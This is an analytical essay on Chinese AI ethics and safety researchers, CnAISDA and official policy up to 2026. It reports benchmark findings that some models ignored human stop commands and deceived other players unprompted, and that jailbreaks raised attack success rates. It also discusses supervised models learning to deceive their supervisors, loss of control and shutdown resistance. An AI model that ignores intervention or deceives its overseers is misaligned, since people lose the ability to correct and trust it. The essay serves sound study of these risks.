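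At the Sanders panel he described two ways people could lose control of AI. They could hand decisions to it, or they could fail to see whether, when and how to step in. The second becomes more likely as systems process information faster than people can follow. Neither depends on a theory of machine motives, and they are probably the most persuasive part of his case.

Zeng's last claim is that there is no scientific evidence that superintelligence can be kept safe enough to avoid catastrophe, and no practical method for doing so. He gave the panel a mathematical reason to doubt that perfect safety is possible. David Hilbert had hoped to show that every true mathematical statement has a proof, that no proof leads to a contradiction, and that a mechanical procedure can settle any mathematical question. Kurt Gödel and Alan Turing showed in the 1930s that this was impossible for any system rich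 enough to include arithmetic. Zeng inferred that mathematically proving an AI to be 100% safe "may not apply", and that researchers can only maximise the level of safety.

The mathematics rules out only a safety checker that works on all programs. Turing proved that no general method can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop, and a perfect safety checker would hit the same limit. Suppose a program first runs another program, P, and does something harmful only if P stops. To judge whether the whole program is safe, the checker would have to know whether P stops, and no method can work that out for every P. Engineers can still write a particular program in a form that allows proof, and have done so for some compilers and small operating systems. With large neural networks, the bigger obstacle is that nobody knows how to define "does not harm people" as a mathematical property.

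If certainty is impossible, a ban that lasts until superintelligence is safe needs some lower standard of evidence, and Zeng did not give one to the panel or in his February interview. Developers could also argue that much of the evidence about safety comes from building stronger systems and testing them. Zeng would probably answer, as he said in the interview, that a superintelligence's capabilities could amplify even minor deviations from human values into catastrophe. In that case, nobody could safely rely on learning from the first serious mistake. The strength of this answer depends on whether dangerous behaviour would show up in weaker systems first.

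### Humans and AI adapting to each other

Most alignment research aims to make AI follow human intentions. In *Super Co-alignment*, Zeng and colleagues argue that this will not be enough for superintelligence. Human feedback, the usual way of training a chatbot to behave, works only while people can judge the system's output, and eventually they will be unable to. Training strong models with feedback from weaker ones may also fail, because the strong model may learn to deceive its supervisor.

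Their proposal combines "external oversight" with "intrinsic proactive alignment." External oversight leaves final decisions to humans and adds automated tools that detect, explain and correct a system's mistaken values. Intrinsic proactive alignment would have the AI develop a sense of self, then the ability to infer what others think and feel, and finally empathy, so that it would consider human wellbeing without being told to. They model this on the evolution of morality in mammals, in which care for offspring gradually extended to mates, kin and larger groups. The proposal needs both parts because an AI that is good at inferring people's thoughts could use that skill to manipulate them if unsupervised, while a supervised AI without empathy may comply only superficially.

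Zeng and colleagues expect AGI and superintelligence to ask for privacy, dignity and a right to exist, and they want humans and AI to work out shared values together for what they call a symbiotic society. Under the proposal, humans would have to respect life, avoid discrimination and respect the privacy of AI, while AI would have to show empathy and altruism, ensure safety and accept constraints. Engineers who thought of safety as a property of the machine would now have to ask whether people deserve good treatment, and whether a machine could deserve it too. Zeng has said the biggest bottleneck to coexistence is "in the humans, not AI", a remark that Sanders read back to him.

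Zeng explains the idea through the Ming dynasty philosopher Wang Yangming, who taught that knowledge and action belong together. In Zeng's account, an AI has neither good nor evil in it before training, and training on human data puts in both. Current alignment aims to teach it to tell them apart, but Zeng thinks a system without understanding cannot really do so. He thinks the final goal is an AI that does good and removes evil. In People's Daily he said that AI should go from 合乎伦理 (complying with ethics) to 拥有道德 (having morality). Here 伦理 is an external standard and 道德 (*daode*) is a quality of the agent. In the same interview he uses 安全 in both of its senses. China Daily translates it as "security" when he is talking about privacy leaks and disinformation, and as "safety" when he is talking about superintelligence.

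The proposal's weakest point is that its remedy resembles the danger. In the February interview, Zeng defined superintelligence as a life-like entity that would develop autonomous consciousness and therefore be less controllable. Yet he wants to build a sense of self into AI because he thinks empathy depends on it. An AI with a self might care about others, but it might also care mostly about itself. Zeng and colleagues would start while AI is still controllable, as parents teach a small child. But children share a long evolutionary history with their parents, which machines don't have.

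When humans and AI shape values together, people who revise their values on the advice of a much cleverer system would also have trouble telling whether they were learning from it or being manipulated. Keeping the ultimate decision with humans helps only if their judgement remains their own. Zeng and colleagues concede that there is "no guarantee" of harmony. *Super Co-alignment* is best read as a research plan, since it cites the group's earlier attempts to give simple agents empathy and altruism but contains no experiments of its own.

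### Testing models with ForesightSafety Bench

The group's work on existing models is more concrete. *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), on which Zeng is last and joint corresponding author, measures how large language models behave across 94 kinds of risk, grouped under 20 headings in three layers. The basic layer covers privacy, hate speech, illegal use, misinformation and harm to children, along with engineering problems such as reward hacking and ignoring an order to stop. The second includes robots, scientific research, social manipulation, the environment, and catastrophic and existential risks such as loss of control and self-replication. The third covers familiar risks in eight areas of use, including healthcare, finance and education.

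They tested 22 models from American and Chinese developers, including the Claude, GPT, Gemini, Llama, DeepSeek, Doubao and Qwen families. They prompted each model directly, then repeated tests with five jailbreak methods, which word or disguise a request to get past a model's safeguards. One of their main measures was the attack success rate, the share of attempts that draw out a harmful response, so lower is better. They also ranked 18 of the models.

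Nearly all the models did well in the basic and industry layers, except on tests of autonomous behaviour, and much worse on scientific research, robots, social behaviour and existential risk. When acting on their own, some fixed on a goal and ignored human intervention commands. In strategic games, some deceived other players without being prompted to. Llama models looked robust when asked directly, but jailbreaks raised their attack success rate by anything from several times to orders of magnitude, while the rate for Claude models sometimes fell. Claude, made by an American company, ranked safest overall, with DeepSeek and GPT close behind, so the Beijing institute was probably not grading by nationality.

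Tong and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, a version optimised for long reasoning, was less safe than the ordinary DeepSeek-V3.2, and took this as evidence of a trade-off between performance and safety. One pair of models can't establish that, since the two may have received different amounts of safety training. In their own results, the newer Gemini 3 Flash Preview had a much lower attack success rate on basic risks than Gemini 2.5 Flash, which suggests the opposite.

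The scores for existential risk need the most caution. A model's choice to seek power in a test scenario does not establish that it would do so in the world, with real tools and people watching. The ranking is also relative, so the safest of 18 models might still be unsafe. The researchers chose the 94 categories themselves, but Zeng told the Sanders panel that his institute had "found" 94 classes of threat, that every one of them had a counterpart in human society, and that AI was therefore a mirror of human failings. People who compile a list of harms from existing research will naturally describe them in terms of human misconduct, so the match may come from the way the list was made as much as from AI.

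### One research programme or two sets of duties

If Zeng's ethics and safety work were separate jobs, his publications should divide by subject. They mostly don't, as the table shows.

| Work | Subjects that Americans would usually call ethics | Subjects that they would usually call safety |
|---|---|---|
| Security Council briefing (2023) | Disinformation, cultural understanding, chatbots that pose as people | Control of weapons, extinction |
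| *Principles on symbiosis for natural life and living artificial intelligence* (2025) | Bias, privacy, respect for life, rights of AI | Ensuring safety, constraints on superintelligence |
| *Super Co-alignment* (2025) | Moral change in humans, empathy | Deception, failure of oversight, superintelligence |
| *ForesightSafety Bench* (2026) | Privacy, hate speech, harm to children | Loss of control, self-replication, power-seeking |
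| *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) | Employment, education, information integrity | Loss of control, dangerous capabilities |

*Principles on symbiosis*, by Zeng, Lu Enmeng and Sun Kang, appeared in the journal *AI and Ethics* and is the clearest example of an ethics paper among the five. *Super Co-alignment* is a technical safety paper by a larger team that also includes Lu and Sun. It cites the earlier paper seven times, all in the section on the final stage of superalignment, and borrows that paper's list of values for humans and AI. This is only one pair of papers, but here the safety work depends on the ethics work for its central idea. Some of the staff also overlap, since Lu co-wrote *ForesightSafety Bench* and belonged to the writing group for the World Internet Conference report.

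The title Zeng uses has changed over time, though his subject has stayed much the same. He gave his 2023 briefing on war and extinction as ethics director. He used that title again in September 2024, along with his UN seat, when he said at a Beijing seminar that risk prevention and safety governance were not about countries competing for influence, as the World Internet Conference's *AI risk prevention and safety governance are not about countries competing* (2024) records. In 2025 and 2026 he has usually appeared as dean of Beijing-AISI, perhaps because the new safety institute needed its dean to represent it. Neither of the two technical papers lists the ethics centre among his five affiliations.

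There is some evidence that his official duties affect what he emphasizes. In 2023 he told the Security Council that human extinction was a risk in both the short and long term. The 2026 report he co-led for the World Internet Conference ranks criminal misuse, false information and failures in critical systems as the most pressing concerns, and describes catastrophic risks as "insufficiently understood". It also leaves out military AI, the main subject of his Security Council briefing.

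The two positions can be reconciled, since a risk may be both very grave and poorly understood, and the report does recommend testing for dangerous capabilities and setting thresholds before deployment. But dozens of companies and institutes contributed to it, including Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent, and a text with so many contributors tends to be more cautious than one person's speech. At a July 2026 seminar held by the same organisation, Zeng talked about poorer countries being less prepared for AI risks and about the UN's role, according to Global Times' *Emerging risks, 'backdoor' incident point to necessity of fairer, inclusive AI*.

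Zeng's research therefore looks like a single programme that he presents differently to different audiences. His kind of ethics is easier to combine with work on extinction risk because it deals with principles, moral character and how humans treat other forms of life, subjects that lead naturally to the question of how a superintelligence might treat humans. His briefing, his remarks to the panel and *Super Co-alignment* do not mention the exploited workers or stolen data that American ethics researchers accused the pause letter's backers of ignoring. A Chinese scholar who worked mainly on those subjects might find it much harder to share a research programme with people who study superintelligence.

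## Xue Lan, Tsinghua and the tie to the state

Unlike Zeng Yi, who started from questions about minds and morality, Xue Lan came to catastrophic risk through the study of government. He earned a doctorate in engineering and public policy at Carnegie Mellon University in 1991 and taught at George Washington University before joining Tsinghua in 1996. He helped to run its school of public policy and management from 2000 to 2018, eventually as dean. Schwarzman College lists crisis management and global governance among his research fields. He is a State Council counsellor and a non-resident senior fellow of the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington.

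Xue chairs the ministry governance committee and heads Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance, which has made recommendations on China's AI policy and held conferences that cover frontier risks. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) found in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* that he had signed two of the first three IDAIS statements. Like Zeng, he therefore belongs to all three kinds of body, if his UN seats on public administration and internet policy count.

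Xue co-wrote a paper on extreme AI risks in October 2023, which *Science* published in May 2024. His co-authors included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, a Tsinghua computer scientist. They warned of "an irreversible loss of human control over autonomous AI systems". According to Sheehan, they also mentioned the possible extinction of humanity and asked the big technology companies to spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety. A paper with so many eminent authors is weak evidence of what Xue himself would have stressed. His own articles and interviews are a better guide, and they are mostly about institutions.

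### AI as a problem of crisis management

Emergency planners use much the same system for floods, epidemics and factory explosions, in which some people monitor the hazard and issue warnings while others respond and repair the damage. The planners need to know how likely and how severe each event is, but not which academic field it belongs to. Under this approach, disinformation and loss of control are both hazards that an institution needs to monitor, and the line between AI ethics and AI safety matters much less than it does to American researchers.

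The link between Xue's field and his view of AI is an inference, but his recent writing fits it well. In a Chinese-language article, *人工智能全球治理的现状与机遇* ("Global AI governance: the current state and opportunities"), Xue (2026) described four connected failures. International bodies overlap and have little power to enforce anything. The leading countries are splitting into blocs. Poorer countries lack computing power and talent, and because the main models learn mostly from English and a few other languages, outsiders define their cultures for them. Countries also test advanced models by different methods and cannot compare the results. Xue called this last failure a matter of survival now that models such as Anthropic's Mythos can find software vulnerabilities on a large scale.

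His remedies are also institutional. He wants the UN to concentrate on helping poorer countries build capacity. Standards organisations and research institutes would work out how to recognise one another's safety tests, and the great powers would settle the most sensitive questions between themselves or in small groups. He also wants rules for how one body accepts another's results, because otherwise dividing up the work would add to the fragmentation.

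Zeng connects ethics and safety through values shared by humans and machines, while Xue gives each problem a place in one system of governance. The ethics in his article is mostly about fairness between countries. He does not discuss cases such as an algorithm wrongly refusing someone a loan, which would be central for many American ethics researchers. A single system can also hide conflicts between aims. Xue wants China to help poorer countries through open-source models, and he wants governments to stop people using AI to design chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Yet once people have downloaded an open model, they can try to remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot take it back. Xue does not discuss how to choose between the two aims when they conflict.

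Xue is also one of the main thinkers behind "agile governance", which he explained to the podcaster Kaiser Kuo at the World Economic Forum's 2026 meeting in Dalian (Kuo published the transcript in *Agile Governance*). Regulators normally gather evidence, consult experts and companies, and then issue thorough rules. Xue said that by the time they finish, the AI has already changed. He argued that regulators should therefore move quickly, accept that their rules will be incomplete and sometimes inaccurate, and stop treating companies as opponents.

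This approach works best for harm that can be repaired. If a hasty rule lets a new kind of fraud through, the regulator can close the gap the following month. After an irreversible loss of control, the danger that Xue and his co-authors warned about in *Science*, the regulator may have no chance to fix the rule. Xue could fairly reply that a law that arrives five years late protects people even less. The argument depends on whether a dangerous system would give warning signs early enough for a quick regulator to act. The same question is the weak point in Zeng's case for a ban on superintelligence.

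### Fu Ying and Xiao Qian

Two of the Tsinghua figures most closely associated with this work came from diplomacy and security. Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs and one of the most senior women in the ministry's history, now leads Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, which has long held dialogues with American think tanks on AI and national security. In 2019 she led the drafting of a set of AI principles, one of which was that AI should be 安全 ("safe" or "secure") and controllable. Given her background, the word probably covered national security as well as the safety of the systems.

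Xiao Qian, the centre's deputy director, argued in April 2025 that the United States and China should rebuild trust to "address the existential risks of AI", according to MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). MIRI, an American research institute that has long warned about superintelligence, compiled the memo to show that China is willing to cooperate, so the memo leaves out much of what Chinese officials say about economic growth.

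Fu and Xiao took up catastrophic risk without careers in AI ethics. Arms control gives diplomats a ready model for it, since rivals can negotiate over a shared danger without trusting each other. Their example slightly weakens the small-pool explanation, because China evidently had people outside the ethics committees who could talk to foreigners about extreme risk, although both women work at the same university as Xue.

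### From rival bids to the Paris launch

The clearest product of this Tsinghua network is the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA). It began as a response to events abroad, starting in November 2023, when Britain and the United States announced AI safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced models and study their risks. Other countries followed, and at the Seoul summit in May 2024 several governments agreed to link their institutes in a network. China attended the summit but did not join the agreement.

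In June 2024 several Chinese speakers at a Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence conference welcomed the idea of a Chinese institute, after the physicist Max Tegmark had raised the subject. That month Zeng announced a "Chinese AI Safety Network". In July the Communist Party's Central Committee used its Third Plenum, a meeting that sets economic and social policy for several years, to call for a system to supervise AI 安全. Some Chinese experts took this as a sign that the leadership might support an institute.

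Several groups then competed for the role. An organisation with a similar name opened in Shanghai in July, and Zeng's Beijing-AISI followed in September. In a speech at the United Nations that month, Zeng showed a slide that named a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network" as a rough equivalent of the foreign institutes. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) traced a website with the same Chinese name to the same month, but the site did not name anyone behind it.

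China still had no official institute when the international network first met in San Francisco in November 2024. It was not among the network's ten founding members, although individual Chinese experts joined some sessions. DigiChina reported private speculation about why: Chinese bureaucracies may have been slow to agree, the organisers may have wanted only friendly governments, or Chinese officials may have feared announcing an institute and then not being invited.

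CnAISDA's website was online by 6 February 2025, when DigiChina described it. The association debuted publicly five days later at an official side event of the Paris AI Action Summit. The Institute for AI International Governance's *"China AI Development and Safety Association" Successfully Hosted an Official Side Event* (2025) records that Xue chaired the meeting and introduced CnAISDA as China's equivalent of an AI safety institute. MIRI's memo gives the founding date as June 2025, probably by confusion with the publication date of Singer and colleagues' paper, which the memo cites.

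The eight founding members were all existing institutions:

- Tsinghua University and Peking University
- the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, where Zeng has worked
- the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, Shanghai AI Laboratory and Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute
- two bodies under the industry ministry: the China Center for Information Industry Development, and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT)

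Neither Beijing-AISI nor its Shanghai counterpart was on the list. Zeng had shown foreign diplomats the network's name five months earlier, but Tsinghua supplied the network's address and telephone number. Singer and colleagues think the loose structure lets the government avoid choosing between competing institutions. The China Center for Information Industry Development is an unusual member because it mainly serves industry and has had little to do with AI. Singer and colleagues suggest that it may provide administrative support, or represent economic development in a group that otherwise leans towards safety.

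### What CnAISDA does

CnAISDA's main job is to represent China in talks with foreign safety institutes. Unlike the British and American institutes, it does not appear to test models itself, and it has no power to make Chinese companies submit theirs for testing. *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, by Singer and colleagues in AI Frontiers, reported after the summer of 2025 that CnAISDA had no dedicated staff or budget and no website in Chinese. The British institute started with £50 million a year and employs more than 100 people.

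Three of CnAISDA's members test models: CAICT, Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. Their tests range from whether a chatbot damages China's national image to whether it gives advice on making dangerous chemicals. But they could do this work without the association. *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts*, a survey by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, identified most of the members as doing work like that of foreign AI safety institutes before CnAISDA existed.

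CnAISDA's English name puts "safety" before "development", but its Chinese name, 中国人工智能发展与安全研究网络, puts development (发展) first and calls it a research network, not an association. The English and Chinese versions of the document it presented in Paris, which Singer and colleagues reproduce, also differ. The English version proposes to "set early warning thresholds" for systems that may pose catastrophic or existential risks. The Chinese version proposes to give early warning (预警) of such systems, without mentioning thresholds. Setting a threshold is a stricter commitment, because somebody has to decide in advance which test result counts as dangerous. The drafters may simply have translated loosely.

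The extent of government support for CnAISDA is only partly clear. Xue's institute stated that Chinese research institutions had set it up "under the support of the Chinese government", and Fu used similar words. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* noted in early 2025 that no government representative had yet endorsed it publicly. An official of the National Development and Reform Commission, China's main economic planning agency, later confirmed that the government backs it, according to AI Frontiers. That confirmation does not establish which ministry supervises the association or whether officials approve its statements in advance.

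Fu's role is just as informal. She announced in Paris and in a newspaper article that CnAISDA was China's equivalent of a safety institute. AI Frontiers calls her CnAISDA's main public spokesperson, yet in mid-2025 its website did not mention her. In her article she also disagreed with Bengio about the danger of open-source models, accepting that they may be easier to misuse but arguing that their openness helps people find problems. This scientific argument also happened to favour Chinese developers, many of whom release open models.

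Since Paris, CnAISDA has mostly held meetings. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025, it held panels on AI governance and renewed safety commitments that 17 Chinese companies had made the previous December. The new version, also voluntary, put slightly more weight on frontier risks, but DeepSeek, which had signed the original, did not sign again. According to AI Frontiers, none of the Chinese companies that signed the separate international commitments begun in Seoul had fulfilled them.

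The association returned to the conference in July 2026 with a closed-door workshop on testing and standards. The more than 70 participants included conference delegates from Britain, the United States, India and other countries, according to the Institute for AI International Governance's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on "Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure"* (2026). Xue spoke on how to assess countries' AI capabilities. Three of the four co-hosts were Tsinghua centres, including Fu's. The discussion was more technical than in Paris, where much of it had been about development and access to AI.

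### Who warned first

If scholars influenced the leadership, their warnings about catastrophic risk should have come before those of officials. The dates below come mainly from Sheehan, Singer and colleagues, MIRI and Concordia AI.

| Date | Experts | Officials |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Gao Wen, a computer scientist at Peking University, co-writes a paper on catastrophe from self-improving AI | Science ministry publishes its committee's *Ethical Norms*, including constant human control |
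| July 2023 | Zeng warns the UN Security Council of extinction | At the same meeting, ambassador Zhang Jun compares AI to a "runaway wild horse" |
| October 2023 | Xue and Yao co-write the paper on extreme risks | Xi launches a global initiative that calls for AI to stay under human control |
| November 2023 | Chinese academics attend the Bletchley summit | China signs a declaration that mentions "catastrophic" harm |
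| July 2024 | Shanghai AI Laboratory and policy advisers, including Xue, call AI safety a global public good | Third Plenum calls for supervision of AI 安全 |
| January–February 2025 | CnAISDA mentions catastrophic and existential risks | Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang calls unchecked AI competition a "gray rhino"; AI enters the national emergency plan |
| April 2025 | Xiao Qian writes of existential risks | The Politburo, the Party's top leadership group, holds a session on AI and warns of "unprecedented" risks |
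| April 2026 | Zeng and Xue join the Sanders panel | |
| July 2026 | | Xi calls for measures against loss of control |

Experts clearly raised the most extreme danger before officials did. Gao and his co-authors argued in 2021 that a self-improving AI would cause a catastrophe unless people took sufficient countermeasures. Officials adopted narrower language about human control, and the best evidence that experts influenced them comes from Xue's committee. In 2021 the committee called for AI to remain under human control at all times, and Xi used nearly the same words two years later. Sheehan takes this as a sign that the top leadership had accepted a principle that only one ministry had previously backed.

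Even this sequence doesn't show whether the scholars or the officials led. A ministry appointed the committee and published its text, so the clause may have come from the scholars, from officials, or from both. By October 2023 the leadership could also have come across the idea in foreign debates about ChatGPT or in preparations for Bletchley. The 2023 Security Council meeting doesn't settle the question either, because Zeng and the ambassador, Zhang Jun, spoke on the same day. Zhang wanted people to be able to "press the stop button at critical moments", which is a fairly strong statement of the control problem for a diplomat.

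Concordia AI reports that China's revised National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI 安全 among the risks that need monitoring, beside animal epidemics, cybersecurity and financial anomalies. That month the Politburo discussed AI 安全 together with disaster prevention and food and drug safety. Xue must have been familiar with this crisis-management approach, but so was every emergency planner in the Chinese state, so the resemblance does not prove that he suggested it. Neither the plan nor the session, as Concordia AI describes them, specified whether the danger was an uncontrollable system, a cyberattack or something more ordinary.

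### Xi's speech of July 2026

On 17 July 2026 Xi opened the World AI Conference, giving its keynote for the first time in the event's nine years. Security was the second of his four main points in the official English text, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (Xi, 2026). He called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to prevent misuse and keep AI "always under human control". Near the end he said that, with AI advancing so quickly, people must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control".

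In the same speech, Xi asked how governments could meet ethical challenges through "adaptive governance", a phrase close to Xue's agile governance. He also listed ethical principles, along with laws and policies, among the ways China keeps AI "safe, secure and controllable". He thus treats ethics as one means of control, not a competing agenda. This supports the idea that official China has no separate ethics and safety camps. But a head of state's speech usually tries to combine every approved theme, so it is poor evidence of how researchers divide among themselves.

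MIRI presents the speech as a warning that AI "could escape human control". That is a fair reading of Xi's sentence on loss of control, but it is stronger than anything he said. He did not mention extinction or superintelligence, or explain how control might fail. His concrete promises were 5,000 training places for people from developing countries, cooperation centres with regional organisations, and weather-warning systems for 30 countries. He also objected to governments "overstretching" national security, a complaint aimed at American restrictions on technology. *China's Xi calls for more global efforts to guide AI*, the Associated Press report by Ng and Chan (2026), led with global cooperation and this complaint.

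Western observers in Shanghai disagreed about how much Xi's remarks on safety meant. In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), Paul Triolo calls them "groundbreaking" and a reason to take China's growing safety community seriously. He quotes a leading AI safety researcher who joked that they "could have been written by me". Alvin Wang Graylin reports in the same collection that contacts close to China's regulators still understood safety mainly as information control. He also found that Chinese labs paid little attention to loss of control and that foreign proposals built around it were unlikely to get far. Triolo is describing official language, which a leader can change quickly, while Graylin is describing the practices of regulators and companies, which may take years to change.

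### Influence on the state or a voice abroad

Singer and colleagues regard CnAISDA's creation as a victory for people who had spent years warning about catastrophic risk. In their account, scholars such as Xue took an idea from international meetings, put it into terms that suited Chinese politics, and gradually got officials to repeat it. Xue's Institute for AI International Governance lists Gao, Yao and Stuart Russell in its *Academic Committee*. Gao is the only scientist to have led a Politburo study session on AI, and Russell is a British computer scientist known for his work on controlling AI. Chinese scholars who worry about extreme risk therefore have contact with both the leadership and the foreign safety community.

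The opposing reading is that the government backs these scholars mainly because it wants to take part in international talks. Singer and colleagues accept much of this too, and consider it the most likely reason for official support of CnAISDA. The association has an English website and no power over Chinese companies, which suits that purpose. In Geopolitechs' *Notes from the Paris AI Action Summit*, a participant noticed that China's official delegation kept a low profile while research institutions announced CnAISDA. Scholars can attend meetings where a minister's presence would be awkward, and their government can later endorse or ignore what they agreed to.

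After Xi's 2026 speech, members of the network repeated the official position in public. Wei Kai of CAICT, whom AI Frontiers counts among CnAISDA's leaders, told state television that the speech had "comprehensively elaborated China's position", according to Fudan University. Xue went further in his October article. He praised the speech as a complete Chinese answer to the world's concerns and said China was filling a vacuum as other countries supplied less safety governance. He called this a strategically timed choice that helped China win international support. It is unusual for somebody so worried about AI risk to discuss safety as a diplomatic opening, and the passage is probably the strongest evidence that Xue acts at least partly as a representative of the state.

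Tsinghua also has this outward role in other fields. On 13 October 2026, Ding Xuexiang met representatives of the business school's advisory board, chaired by Tim Cook, to discuss AI governance. According to Xinhua's *Chinese vice premier discusses AI with Tsinghua SEM advisory board members* (2026), he welcomed their support for the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which 29 countries founded in Shanghai that July. Here the university gave a Chinese leader an audience of foreign executives, which is different from giving the leadership scientific advice.

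A wish to be heard abroad does not explain everything, since the emergency plan and the Party's internal sessions were addressed mainly to Chinese officials. In January 2025 China's cybersecurity standards committee also published a draft plan that included future standards on loss of control and on testing. These steps are hard to explain if the concern is only for show, but they are early. Triolo found little public sign by mid-2026 that even Shanghai AI Laboratory could demand access to other companies' models before release.

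The evidence suggests that the Chinese government uses these scholars to represent it abroad and listens to them selectively at home. Their influence is clearest in official language, weaker in standards, and hardest to find in binding rules for companies. It would be much harder to call them mere representatives if Chinese regulators required developers to test for loss of control before releasing a model, and adopted methods from the Tsinghua or Shanghai researchers.

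### Looking for public disagreement

Xue's and Zeng's published statements on AI risk include no clear example of opposing the Chinese government, which makes the two scholars harder to regard as independent. Zeng's support for a ban on developing superintelligence goes beyond official policy, but he addressed it to all countries. His call to slow down a little hardly counts as dissent, since the Party's own newspaper, People's Daily, printed it. Fu disagreed openly with a Canadian scientist. In his October article, Xue criticises the United States for export controls, the European Union for delaying its AI rules, and the international network of safety institutes for excluding others.

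Xue comes closest to disagreeing with his own government in his comments on the UN. Chinese leaders regularly argue that the UN should be at the centre of AI governance, as Ding did at Davos in January 2025. Xue agrees that it has the broadest legitimacy and calls it the "main channel". But he also wrote that it lacks the resources and ability to carry out decisions, and doubted that its strict procedures could keep up with AI. He would keep capacity-building as one of its core tasks and move the most sensitive matters elsewhere. The Chinese government was already preparing to discuss AI directly with the United States and had backed CnAISDA's talks outside the UN, so Xue may have been describing its practice more frankly than its leaders do in speeches.

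Xi had presented the new organisation, WAICO, mostly as help for developing countries. Xue endorsed that purpose, then proposed that its first working groups deal with AI-designed weapons, attacks on critical infrastructure and loss of control. He did not correct Xi or say that the speech had left anything out. An adviser who wanted more attention to catastrophic risk might well accept the leader's framework and ask for safety to come first within it. Xue's proposal would look the same if officials had already decided on those working groups and were using him to prepare the public.

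The lack of open disagreement is therefore hard to interpret. Xue may agree with the government, or he may raise objections privately as a counsellor and keep them out of print. Singer and colleagues note that Chinese university presidents are generally Party officials and that research priorities follow national goals, so open criticism can damage a scholar's career even where nobody forbids it. For the same reason, Xue's praise for a speech Xi had already given is weak evidence of his own opinions. The 2023 paper is better evidence, because in it Xue put his name to a warning about human extinction, which went further than Xi's own speech on AI risk nearly three years later.

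## Scholars active on one side, and where they disagree

Scholars known mainly for one subject are a better test of whether Chinese researchers divide into camps than Zeng and Xue, whose posts require them to speak on a wide range of AI problems. If China had camps like the American ones, computer scientists who fear catastrophe would treat work on bias and privacy as a distraction, and ethicists would treat superintelligence as science fiction.

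### Computer scientists who warn of catastrophe

Andrew Yao, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist at Tsinghua, co-wrote the 2023 paper on extreme risks with Xue. In July 2025 he, Xue and Fu Ying signed the Shanghai Consensus, the statement from the fourth IDAIS meeting. The signatories saw growing evidence that advanced AI systems "may deceive humans and escape our control", according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025). Their three demands, none of which concerns fairness, privacy or jobs, were safety assurances from developers, verifiable global red lines for AI behaviour, and investment in AI that is safe by design.

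Yao was not on the ministry governance committee in June 2019, and Concordia AI's description of him mentions his prize but no ethics post. He could still belong to the national AI ethics sub-committee, where Zeng is the only confirmed member. Either way, he has access to senior officials, evidently because of his fame in computer science. Before the 2025 World AI Conference, he and Geoffrey Hinton met Chen Jining, Shanghai's Party secretary and a member of the Politburo.

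There is less evidence on Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of the search company Baidu who is now at Tsinghua. He signed the 2023 extinction statement and, like Yao, was not on the 2019 ministry committee. The statement is a single sentence, so signing it doesn't show how someone would rank extinction against bias or fraud. Yao and Zhang therefore fit the description of safety specialists without an ethics seat, but their signatures don't show hostility to ethics research.

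### Ethicists and the question of superintelligence

Chen Xiaoping directs the robotics laboratory at the University of Science and Technology of China, which built the prize-winning service robot KeJia. In 2018 the Chinese Association for Artificial Intelligence asked him to set up an ethics committee and draft guidelines. He proposed a three-level system in a June 2019 interview with Xinhua, *China addresses building ethical AI*. The basic mission of AI is at the top and rarely changes. Ethical rules come next, and below them are compulsory codes for particular applications, such as product standards and industry regulations.

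Chen wanted the mission to include maximising benefits as well as restraint. He asked how to weigh higher productivity against the harm to people who lose their jobs, and how AI could help with an ageing population and the uneven distribution of resources. These questions overlap with the concerns of American ethics researchers, but he is much friendlier to industry. He said that AI research leaders at Microsoft and Jinri Toutiao, a Chinese news platform, had expressed support for his plan. Much of the American dispute is about corporate power, and an ethics committee that companies welcome has less reason to challenge them over it.

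Superintelligence does not come up in the interview. Chen came closest to it in SHINE's *Committee to prepare draft ethics guide*, where he said of humanoid robots in the home that "no one knows for sure what kind of risks it may bring". Both pieces predate ChatGPT, and few ethicists were discussing superintelligence then, so its absence in 2019 is weak evidence of what he thinks now.

Duan Weiwen, the philosopher on the World Internet Conference's AI safety programme, has moved closer to the subject of catastrophic risk. In 2026 he was an expert adviser on a report about superintelligence from Fudan University in Shanghai. Another adviser, the legal scholar Cao Jianfeng, sits on the AI ethics and governance committee of the Chinese Association for Artificial Intelligence, which is probably the successor to the one Chen founded. Duan and Cao evidently thought the subject worth their time,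 but advisers don't necessarily agree with everything in a report, so their role is weak evidence of how dangerous they think superintelligence is.

The lead author of the same report is Yang Qingfeng, a philosopher at Fudan's Institute of Technology Ethics for Human Future. Wang Guoyu, a Fudan philosopher who specialises in the ethics of technology, neither wrote nor advised on it, so its argument can't be taken as her opinion of superintelligence.

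### Yang Qingfeng's case for an ethics of superintelligence

*Catastrophic Risks of Super-Intelligence and Pluralistic Countermeasures* (Yang, 2025) compared the remedies that scientists had proposed. Yang considered superalignment logically sound but paradoxical, since it requires the weak to defeat the strong. He called another remedy, feeding models synthetic data until they degrade, controversial. He proposed an AI whose highest principle is to treat humans as ends. If people told it to shut down, it would do so without trying to talk them out of it or copying itself to survive. The proposal therefore addresses loss of control in the sense that safety researchers use. However, it assumes that developers can get a superintelligence to adopt the principle, which is the problem that superalignment is trying to solve.

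His team's report, *Risk Transformation and Ethical Responses in the Age of ASI* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), came out at the World AI Conference on 17 July 2026, the day Xi spoke there. It calls the risk of artificial superintelligence (ASI) "existential". The team mostly means that ASI would change what it is to be human and how people live with one another, rather than cause extinction, as an English reader would assume. They also ask whether humanity could keep overall control.

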